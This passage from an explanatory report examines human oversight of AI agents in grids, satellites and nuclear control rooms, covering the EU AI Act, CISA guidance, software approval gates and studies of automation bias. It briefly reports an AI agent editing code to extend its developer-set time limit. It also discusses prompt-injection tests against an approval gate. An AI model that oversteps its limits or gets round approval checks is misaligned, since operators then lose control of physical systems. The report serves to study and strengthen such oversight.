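The Act requires the measures to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, which implies that some high-risk systems will be autonomous. For most high-risk systems, including those used in power grids, it does not require a person to approve an action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it. Some exemptions apply to the police and border authorities.

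An agent that closed the breaker by itself could satisfy Article 14 if an operator could monitor, override and stop it. But the article sets no minimum time for the operator to react, and a stop button is of little use once the line is live. In its September 2025 paper on automated decision-making, *TechDispatch 2/2025*, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns against assuming that human operators will catch every anomaly. It adds that lawmakers who start from an overly simple picture of oversight may write duties that are unclear or lack detail. This comment is about oversight rules in general, but it fits Article 14, which depends heavily on the word "effectively".

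#### Which systems in critical infrastructure count

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every AI system in those sectors qualifies. Operating a satellite is not on the list, although a communications satellite might count as part of critical digital infrastructure. The owner of an Earth-observation satellite could let an agent reconnect its batteries without coming under this entry.

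A great deal depends on what a "safety component" is, and the definition changed in 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component can qualify in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property

The provider determines the intended purpose. The preamble adds that a system does not have a safety function if it is meant only for user assistance, automation, efficiency or similar aims. A company could describe the breaker agent as a tool for restoring power sooner, which would keep it out of the first category. The agent would probably still fall into the second, because a wrong decision could send electricity through a fallen line.

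A copilot that only recommends closing the breaker is harder to classify, because its mistake endangers someone only if the operator accepts the recommendation. One could argue that the operator's check removes the danger, or that a component is dangerous when people can be expected to follow its bad advice. The definition does not mention human approval, so it does not settle which reading is correct.

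A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that judgement, but must document it before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

#### When Article 14 applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed in order to comply were late. The postponement is in Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

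| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market when the rules start | Only after a significant change in their design |

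The exemption in the last row leaves a large gap. According to the Act's preamble, it covers every unit of a type and model if at least one was lawfully on the market in time. If a supplier sold its first breaker agent in November 2027, a private utility could buy an identical one in 2029, and the Act would not require either agent to meet Article 14.

Suppliers of LLM agents may find the exemption hard to keep, because they tend to replace the underlying model often, and a new model could well count as a significant change. The exemption therefore gives them a reason to keep the old model, even when an update would make the agent more reliable. Keeping the old model does have some value for safety, because its test results still apply.

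The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* amends the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take these requirements, including human oversight, "into account" when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI safety components. Aviation's existing authorities remain in charge and keep their certification procedures. EASA had already drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the same requirements in the original AI Act. Aircraft makers will therefore deal with the human oversight requirements of Article 14 mainly through EASA's rules.

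### The CISA guidance on industrial control

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies made the most direct statement about LLMs, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as those at a dam or a water treatment works. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian agencies for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, published the guidance with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain and Canada.

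The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can make up plausible but false information. By safety they mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm. The advice would not stop an LLM from ordering spare parts, but deciding whether a fallen line is safe to switch on is clearly a safety decision. An LLM that only advised the operator would not be making that decision, but it could still mislead the operator, which the agencies also warn about.

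They also use the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into layers, to describe where different kinds of AI are usually found in a plant.

| Layer | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies data for training other models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that warn operators about equipment |
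| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents, often working on data exported from the plant |

LLMs are thus normally used in the office layers, away from the equipment controls. The table describes common practice and does not forbid using an LLM in a lower layer, but other advice in the guidance supports the same separation. The agencies prefer plants to push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. An assistant that read exported data would fit this design, but an agent with access to the breaker would not.

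If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the plant's existing process for reviewing changes. If it influences control directly, the agencies urge caution, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to add points where a person has to step in. For example, this could happen when a reading crosses a safety threshold or when two sensors disagree.

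Operators also need a way to judge the AI without relying on it. The agencies suggest training them to compare its output with other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear. If the AI fails or its performance drops too low, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The underlying principle, according to the agencies, is that "[u]ltimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

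The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties of its own. The agencies cite no failure rate or test of LLMs to support their warning, so it is best read as expert judgement. That judgement is reasonable, because agents have been inconsistent on repeated runs and a clean test record proves little about rare failures. The agencies also point out that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, so a plant owner who disagreed with the warning would have few recognised ways to prove an LLM safe enough.

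### Which texts ban autonomy?

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an AI that acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on airline crews, reactor operators and grid operators | Binding and in force | Qualified people must stay on duty; some automation may act alone |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Binding, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Allowed if people can oversee, override and stop it |
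| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Evidence first, up to Level 2 |
| EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 | Draft for comment, June 2026 | Explores it |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024 | Step-by-step introduction, with assurance of safety |
| NRC scale | Plan, 2023 | More scrutiny as autonomy rises |
| British, Canadian and US nuclear paper | Advice, September 2024 | Safeguards to match autonomy and consequences |
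| NERC white paper | Advice | AI supports the operator |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | Advice, December 2025 | No safety decisions by LLMs; limited control without a person |

None of these texts bans autonomous AI outright. The CISA guidance comes closest for language models, but it is voluntary and limited to safety decisions. The staffing rules are binding and prevent a company from handing a whole cockpit or control room to an agent, but they still allow software to take particular actions, as autopilots and protective relays already do.

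The aviation and nuclear regulators mainly demand evidence. EASA's finding on reduced crews best shows how strict they can be, because years of research on much more familiar automation failed to meet the standard. Article 14, by contrast, mainly requires that a person can intervene, so even a system with an excellent record would need a way for someone to stop it. The Act has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

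Better models would therefore loosen only some of these limits. A more reliable agent could satisfy EASA or the NRC sooner, and might lead CISA and its partners to revise their warning. But it would still need an overseer under Article 14, and an airline would still need two pilots until the FAA changed its rule.

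## How is an oversight loop built so that a person can stop the agent?

A person is guaranteed to be able to stop an agent only if the agent cannot act until that person agrees. The person must also understand the proposed action well enough, and early enough, to refuse it if it is bad. Ordinary software can enforce the wait for approval, but an experimental satellite agent from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) shows how easily a design can leave this to the language model instead.

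### The DLR satellite agent

*Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (Campanelli and Hiebl, 2025) connects a language model to NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. NOS3 runs flight software against simulated hardware and receives commands through ordinary ground software. The model runs on a local computer, so no mission data goes to an outside company.

Three programs share the work. One compares telemetry with fixed limits, which takes no language model. Another uses the model to write short status summaries. The third, the Procedure Agent, uses the model to diagnose faults and propose commands. Campanelli and Hiebl demonstrated the system on a damaged solar panel:

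1. Someone tells the simulator to cut one panel to half its normal efficiency.
2. The telemetry program finds the battery at 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24, and puts an alert on the operator's dashboard.
3. The operator asks the Procedure Agent for a diagnosis. The agent reads the latest telemetry, which shows a low solar array voltage in full sunlight, and searches the operating procedures for a match.
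4. The agent reports that the panels are producing too little power and recommends turning off non-essential equipment.
5. The operator asks for the procedure. The agent looks up the command and displays it with a reason and two buttons, "Confirm" and "Reject", then waits.
6. The operator clicks "Confirm", and the agent passes the command to the ground software, which transmits it. Later telemetry shows the switch off and the battery draining more slowly.

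The demonstration is better evidence that the parts work together than that the agent can diagnose faults. In its published reasoning, the agent attributes the low power to "the recently simulated panel degradation", but no telemetry could have revealed that the degradation was simulated. Campanelli and Hiebl report only this scenario, in which the operator never clicks "Reject". They leave it to future research to measure diagnostic accuracy and how well the human check works.

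### Does the software block an unconfirmed command?

Nothing in the published design prevents the agent from sending a command that the operator hasn't confirmed. Asking for confirmation and sending a command are separate tools, and the agent can call either. The system prompt, the model's standing instructions, contains an instruction that confirmation is mandatory. But Campanelli and Hiebl describe no check in the sending tool that would refuse an unconfirmed command or compare the command with the one the operator saw. They call for "strictly enforced" confirmation, but their design relies on the model to follow its instructions.

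A model will usually follow such an instruction, but it still has access to the tool that performs the forbidden action. The model might take "that looks right" in the chat for approval, lose track of the rule during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction in a document it retrieves. It might also try to get around the rule. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", an agent that runs experiments, reached a time limit set by its developers and tried to edit the code to extend it.

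A gate outside the model is an ordinary program between the agent and the satellite. It refuses any command that lacks a record of approval. The model cannot create that record, so if it fails to request approval, the gate blocks the command.

With the gate, operators also don't have to run thousands of trials after every model update to show that the agent reliably asks before acting. Engineers can inspect the gate, and it stays the same when the model changes.

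Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built such a gate for an assistant meant for electricity control rooms. When the model proposes a restricted action, the software around it suspends the action and issues a single-use approval code that is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs. The agent therefore cannot reuse an approval or apply it to a different action. The operator approves through a prompt on the screen, and typing agreement in the chat has no effect.

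When Mylonas and colleagues removed this software gate and reran the same model, it carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval, so the safety had come from the gate rather than the model's caution. They did not compare the gate with an instruction to ask first, so the result does not show how often a prompt like DLR's would fail. With the gate in place, hostile inputs led the model to propose tools outside its permitted list 15 times in 590 runs, and the gate blocked all 15 proposals.

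DLR could probably have added a gate with its existing ground software, Yamcs. Yamcs checks a user's privileges before it accepts a command, then assigns the command to a queue according to who sent it and how significant it is. Depending on the queue, Yamcs sends the command at once, stores it or rejects it, and it has functions for accepting or rejecting stored commands. If an agent had its own account and its critical commands always went to a blocked queue, it could propose those commands but not send them. The account would also need to lack permission to release the queue, or the agent could approve its own commands.

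### What the agent may do, and what it must ask about

Read-only access is the simplest protection. An agent that can read telemetry but has no account on the commanding system cannot send a bad command, whatever its instructions are. Campanelli and Hiebl mention that the European Space Agency has deployed an LLM-based assistant on operational missions to help flight controllers diagnose anomalies.

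*Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes two EUMETSAT agents with different kinds of access. Mofie only answers questions, using manuals, requirements and problem reports. Alex follows flight control procedures by operating mission control software and a satellite simulator. Vicente and colleagues built both to learn about the technology, not for use in production.

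When an agent has read-only access, a person has to enter every command, which takes time and allows typing mistakes. Read-only access also does not protect against bad advice, because a controller who trusts the agent can carry it out by hand.

An agent with command access needs a rule for when to ask. DLR's agent must ask before any command that changes the state of the spacecraft. This is easy to understand, but on a busy day it could produce so many requests that people stop reading them, a problem that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call approval fatigue. The alternative is to sort actions by how easily someone could reverse them and how much time there is to ask. For a satellite, the result might look like this:

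| | Time to ask | No time to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Turning off a camera to save power: one person approves | Turning off the same camera as the battery runs down: a fixed rule acts, and people review it afterwards |
| Hard to reverse | Changing orbit: a simulation and a second reviewer before approval | A battery fault out of radio contact: safe mode, or another response that engineers have tested in advance |

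Sorting saves people's attention for the decisions that most need it, but experts have to do the sorting and can get it wrong. For example, they might class turning off a heater as reversible because someone can turn it on again, but the fuel line it protects may freeze within a few hours. A gate that checks each command separately could also allow a dangerous combination, such as turning off all the heaters one by one when it may be safe to turn off only one.

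### Checking the command before it goes

Ordinary software can reject many bad commands before a person has to consider them. Yamcs' *CommandOptions Sheet* lets engineers list conditions that must hold before the system sends a particular command. For the tripped battery switch, one condition might be that the battery's temperature is normal. In the grid assistant, disabling the check on each request's form let 18 of 36 malformed requests through.

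Someone has to foresee each danger and update the rules as the hardware ages. Rules can also block the right action. A damaged satellite may need a command that would be reckless on a healthy one, so operators need a way to override a rule, and the agent must not have access to that override.

A simulation can catch a command that breaks no rule but would have a bad effect, as the digital twin could for Perseverance's route on Mars. Running it takes time, and its accuracy depends on how well it models the machine's present condition. If the battery has a short circuit that the simulation does not include, reconnecting it will look safe. An agent's own wrong diagnosis could cause this error if the agent also sets up the simulation, so the starting conditions should come from telemetry or a person.

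Yamcs has a simpler option, a dry run that prepares a command without sending it. A reviewer can then see exactly what the system would transmit, but not how the command would affect the satellite.

A second person could also review the command. In the DLR demonstration, the same operator asks for the diagnosis and the remedy, then approves the remedy. By that point, the operator has accepted the agent's account of the fault. Someone who has not followed the conversation may question it. Requiring two people also means that one stolen password is not enough to send a command.

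IBM's *SET COMMANDAPPROVAL (Specifies whether command approval is required)*, a manual page for server administrators, describes an approval step from ordinary computing. The server holds certain commands in a queue until an approval administrator accepts them. It doesn't check their syntax before queuing them, so the approver may have to consider commands that could never work. A control room would do better to run automatic checks before a command reaches the approver.

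The second reviewer takes up staff time and may delay an urgent repair. The review is more useful if that person starts from the telemetry, which gives them a chance of reaching a different diagnosis. Two people who read the same summary by the same agent can easily make the same mistake.

### When nobody answers

A request for approval may arrive while the controller is on the phone, so designers have to decide what happens if no one responds. Usually, the system cancels the action. IBM's server rejects a waiting command after 72 hours, and the approval codes in the grid assistant expire after five minutes unless the system's operator sets a different limit. Campanelli and Hiebl describe no time limit for DLR's agent, which waits until someone clicks.

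An expiry time helps keep a person from approving an old proposal after conditions have changed. A command to turn off equipment may make sense at 23.5 volts but not an hour later, after the satellite has recharged in sunlight. Even five minutes can be too long in a fast-moving emergency. A stronger design would recheck the relevant telemetry when the command is sent, which Yamcs' transmission conditions could do.

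Correct commands also expire if nobody approves them in time. A satellite in low orbit may pass over a ground station for only about ten minutes, so a missed request can mean waiting for the next pass. Cancelling is a safe default only if the satellite can survive the wait. If its last healthy battery is running down, doing nothing could lose the mission, so the design needs a fallback that requires no approval. On most satellites this fallback is safe mode, which works even if the ground systems, the agent and the radio link have all failed.

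### Records for later review

DLR's dashboard logs anomalies, proposed commands, actions and operator inputs, and a database keeps the telemetry from each simulation. After an accident, investigators can use these records to compare what the agent recommended with what the satellite was doing, which can help prevent another.

Passi and Singh give an example in which only such a review revealed the mistake. A biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the agent's averages fell within the accepted range, and checking only the final numbers would not have revealed the mistake.

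Storing records takes little effort compared with reading them. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking the agent for a summary is a poor substitute for reading the record, since model-generated explanations of an agent's actions are often incomplete or wrong. The grid assistant avoids part of this problem because the software around the model logs every tool call, its inputs, the result, and any approval or refusal, regardless of what the model outputs about its actions.

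### Tests in grid and nuclear control rooms

Mylonas and colleagues tested their assistant on a simulation of the Greek transmission network that used historical measurements. The model chooses among nine tools, three of which need approval: one simulates power line failures, and two start forecasts. None of them opens or closes a real circuit breaker, so the experiment tested the approval gate only on actions that could do little harm.

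The software enforces three rules besides approval. The model may use only tools on a fixed list, may take only a limited number of steps, and may not write numbers into its answers. Instead, it writes a label such as "F1", which the software replaces with the matching value from the simulation or the measurements, along with its unit and time. When Mylonas and colleagues removed these protections, only 39% of the answers had support for every number they contained.

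The four rules held in all 590 runs with the main model and in all 1,416 runs of a separate comparison of four models. The tests included false claims of authority, instructions hidden in data and attempts to reuse an old approval. By the usual formula, the violation rate could still be as high as about one in 470 after 1,416 runs without a violation, and the real uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat only 118 tasks. The rules are also ordinary code that others can inspect, which is at least as strong a reason for confidence as the test results. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that took about two seconds.

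The model's proposals can still be wrong with the gate in place. In 3 of 60 approval tasks, the model proposed simulating the failure of one power line when the request was for two. The gate correctly held each proposal for approval, but an operator would have had to compare it with the original request to notice the mistake. The model also sometimes answered from the wrong source, such as giving a solar forecast for a question about wind. Each answer names its source, so an operator could catch this. Nobody has tested whether operators do, because software gave the approvals in these experiments. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with people in a simulated control room.

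*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for nuclear control rooms that estimates how likely the operator is to make an error and adjusts the agent's freedom accordingly. One part simulates the operator's attention, memory and movements to predict how long a task will take. Another uses a language model to judge how conditions such as stress and complexity affect the chance of a mistake. A safety gate combines their results into a single risk estimate. The agent may help the operator find the right screen when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it may only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and a person must approve any action.

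This could reduce unnecessary requests, since the need for approval depends on the level of danger. But it has two weaknesses. A language model supplies part of the risk estimate, so an error by that model could let an action through without approval, whereas the grid assistant's gate does not depend on a model's judgement. The system also requires approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, which gives that operator another task. In the test exercise, it rated one operator's mental workload and time pressure at 100 out of 100. Sending the approval request to a less busy colleague might work better.

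Xiao and colleagues tested their system with a reactor shutdown procedure on a full-scale control room simulator. They recruited three graduate students in nuclear engineering, though their discussion mentions six participants. No licensed operators took part. The predicted task times agreed with the students' mouse movements, and the workload estimates agreed with their questionnaires. Xiao and colleagues claim in their summary that the system can constrain unsafe recommendations, but they report no case in which the gate stopped one.

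| | DLR satellite agent | Grid assistant | NuHF-Claw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Every command that changes the spacecraft's state | Three of nine tools | Actions above a risk threshold |
| What enforces it | An instruction to the model | Software outside the model | A risk estimate that partly depends on a language model |
| Test | One simulated solar fault | 118 tasks, repeated with four models | Reactor shutdown on a simulator |
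| People in the test | No operator trial reported | None | Graduate students |
| Did the gate stop a bad action? | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |

The grid assistant has by far the strongest evidence that its gate works, but none of the three has evidence that working operators use a gate well.

### What the person needs

A perfect gate is of little use if the person in charge of it cannot tell a good command from a bad one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what someone would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

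| Condition | What it requires | On DLR's approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Knowing enough about the situation, the options and their effects | Partly met: telemetry, command and reasons are visible |
| Causal power | Being able to make a real difference to the outcome | Doubtful: "Reject" works if the agent obeys its instructions |
| Self-control | Being able to decide and carry the decision through | Depends on the shift, not the screen |
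| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | Depends on the job and its incentives |

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A controller who lacks one of them can neither provide effective oversight nor fairly be blamed. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility in human oversight, gives some evidence that people feel this way themselves. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The finding concerns their feelings, not whether they would have prevented the crash.

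DLR's screen gives the operator fairly good access to the facts. It shows live readings and graphs next to the agent's alerts, so an operator can check whether the voltages are low. But it shows the command as a switch number and a state, so the operator has to know which equipment that switch controls. An example elsewhere in the paper gives "shedding non-essential load X" as the reason for a command that sets a switch to 1. In the solar panel scenario, 0 means off, so by that convention the command would turn the equipment on. This may be only a slip in the paper, but an operator who read the reason and skipped the numbers would approve the opposite of what they intended. The screen could help by displaying the equipment's present and expected states in plain words, taken from the command database rather than the model.

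Causal power is the weakest point. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is not connected to anything. "Reject" would be one if the agent sent the command anyway. Even if "Reject" works, an operator who rejects a bad remedy still has a failing satellite, and needs the ordinary commanding screen and enough time to send a better one. Campanelli and Hiebl also do not describe a button for halting the agent mid-task.

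No screen can guarantee an operator's self-control or good intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it, and a night shift spent watching a healthy satellite may come close. Intentions can suffer when the person who checks the agent is also judged on how quickly they clear faults. Holding people to account can make them more careful, but if they have to write a report every time they overrule the system, they may approve a doubtful command to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a short reason for approvals as well as rejections would remove that incentive, but it would slow everyone down.

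*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, links these conditions to the overseer's work. It suggests that designers can make good intentions more likely by making the job satisfying, though they cannot stop a person with bad intentions.

Passi and Singh name four components of agent oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, yet companies often focus on it because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

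DLR's screen fits this description in part. It gives the operator a good deal to observe, but without a measured error rate, the operator cannot know which kinds of diagnosis to distrust. The published design also gives the operator little control beyond approving or rejecting each command. It would be useful to let the operator limit the agent in advance, for example by forbidding it from operating the battery switches during an eclipse. The operator can intervene at a good moment, before a command is transmitted, but whether the intervention is timely depends on how long the operator needs to check the diagnosis and how long the battery will last.

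The two accounts overlap, since knowledge and observation provide access to the facts, while control and timely intervention provide causal power. Sterz and colleagues also consider the state of the person overseeing the agent, which a designer who thinks only about the interface could miss. Passi and Singh add the moment before the agent starts, when setting limits takes less effort than catching mistakes later.

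Both accounts could guide a test that DLR has not yet reported. Researchers could give flight controllers a mix of correct and subtly wrong commands, under realistic time limits, and count how many wrong ones the controllers reject. They could then repeat the test without the graphs, with a plain description of each switch, or with controllers writing down their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's. Sterz and colleagues note that this last step may make people less likely to defer to the agent's answer, though people tend to like such systems less.

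## Do people catch the model's mistakes?

In experiments where researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice, many followed it, including experts. Most of these experiments tested doctors. The evidence from spaceflight is more limited, and the most useful evidence is about an assistant called Daphne.

### Astronauts with an assistant

Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University began work in 2018 on Daphne, an assistant for crews too far from Earth to wait for mission control. A signal to Mars and back takes up to 45 minutes. Daphne monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide. When the readings are abnormal, it compares them with known faults, suggests a cause and finds the repair procedure. A language model now handles the conversation, but the answers come largely from a database of equipment and faults, so Daphne is less likely to make things up than a general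 chatbot.

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) describes a test in which 12 participants each tried to resolve five faults with Daphne and five without it, in a virtual model of a NASA habitat. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the participants were graduate students, and with Daphne they resolved more faults in less time and had a lower mental workload. But their self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly, and they would need to understand what the spacecraft was doing to spot a bad recommendation.

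The advantage disappeared in the real habitat, HERA, at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Engineers, pilots and other professionals lived there in crews of four for 45 days at a time, and Daphne made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults.

Selva offered some possible reasons in a podcast interview, TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025). The HERA crews had more training than the students and more time to practise with Daphne. They also had a better alternative to it. Students working without Daphne had a manual of about ten pages, whereas the crews had a one-page emergency chart, taken from space station operations, that matched each pattern of readings to a cause and a procedure. Selva suspects that a chart is good enough for simple or familiar faults, and that an assistant would help more with complex or unknown ones. The HERA study could not settle that,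 but it suggests caution about any trial that compares a copilot with a poor substitute, because real control rooms have good charts and people who know them well.

The professionals scored lower than the students on trust in Daphne, but the groups were so small that chance could easily explain the difference. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports average trust scores of 30.7 for 12 students in the laboratory and 26.0 for 16 HERA crew members working alone.

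These comparisons show whether Daphne helps, but not what people do when it is wrong. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Thirty people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent whose accuracy was high, medium or low, depending on their group. Accuracy significantly affected people's performance and their confidence in their answers, but not their trust in the agent. That is worrying, because people who recognise a poor adviser should trust it less. But with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust.

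The participants also performed better, and trusted the agent more, when it explained its recommendations. In a second experiment, Dutta, Josan and colleagues varied how uncertain Daphne's diagnosis was (*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, 2026). People did worse when it was uncertain, and detailed explanations with numerical likelihoods helped most in those cases. A displayed likelihood warns the user to be careful, but a confident wrong diagnosis comes with no such warning. Language models make many confident mistakes. In the Princeton tests, even GPT-5.5 was more confident in a success than in a failure only 72% of the time.

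There is also a limit that no simulation can remove. As Selva pointed out, participants know that nobody will really run out of oxygen.

### Other operators

Several other teams have built language-model assistants for operators, or tried them on stand-ins for operators, but did not measure whether people catch the assistant's mistakes. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) gave an assistant called Harmony to seven analog astronauts, people who live on Earth as if they were on a space mission. They compared the astronauts' experience of using it in ordinary surroundings and at a desert research station. The Austrian Space Forum's *Staying Alive* (2024) describes an experiment in which a crew worked with no support, with a chatbot, with human help that arrived after a ten-minute delay, or with both. This design can show whether a chatbot adds anything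 to human help, but it doesn't compare good advice with bad.

*Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning* (Li and Whittle, 2025) presents a prototype that plans spacewalks, but leaves tests of crew trust and responses to anomalies for later. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected ChatGPT to an electrically heated model of a reactor's cooling loops, where it turns sensor readings into plain-language analysis and safety recommendations. Their main accuracy figure, a typical error of 1.4°C, is for a separate neural network that predicts temperatures, so it doesn't measure whether an operator would notice a bad recommendation. Xiao and colleagues did study people working with their agent in a nuclear control room simulator, but the only participants were three students.

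Research on pilots is older and more discouraging. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which faulty advice from earlier kinds of decision aid led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. The more recent *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared a system that recommends a decision to pilots with one that supports them continuously while they work towards their own. The pilots' comments suggested that they preferred help with gathering information quickly to recommendations.

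Trials with language models are much larger in medicine, where a doctor's task is similar in some ways. The doctor infers a hidden cause from incomplete measurements, then chooses a treatment that could do harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

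In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors who received some wrong advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

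These averages probably understate how much wrong advice hurts. They include three cases with sound advice, so if all the damage occurred in the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. They also include doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, since only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial did not include a group without AI, so it cannot show that these doctors would have done better on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have such a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. The Pakistani trial also did not include untrained doctors, so the training may have helped, but it was clearly not enough.

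Experience gives people some protection against a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A flight controller with twenty years of service might therefore resist bad advice much better than a trainee but still accept a lot of it. Like the radiologists, an operator would also see a new copilot give good advice at first, on routine faults that it handles well.

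People were harder to mislead in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), where doctors rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one when the agent was wrong. These switches were more common when doctors saw the agent's output early and had little help interpreting it. Some doctors also didn't adopt the agent's correct suggestions.

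### A copilot in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement, in which people check the model's work. Its clinicians write their own notes, diagnosis and treatment plan, and a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check each part as they finish it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing but may leave the plan unchanged.

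*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which visits had involved AI, reviewed the records of 5,666 of them. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. The diagnostic figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits.

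Installing the software was not enough to get this result. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to help the others, and showed clinicians how often they acted on alerts compared with their peers. During the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes before an alert appeared.

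OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. A later randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had more modest results. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Clinicians with the tool again produced better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The trial could have missed a modest benefit to patients, because failures were so rare that detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates.

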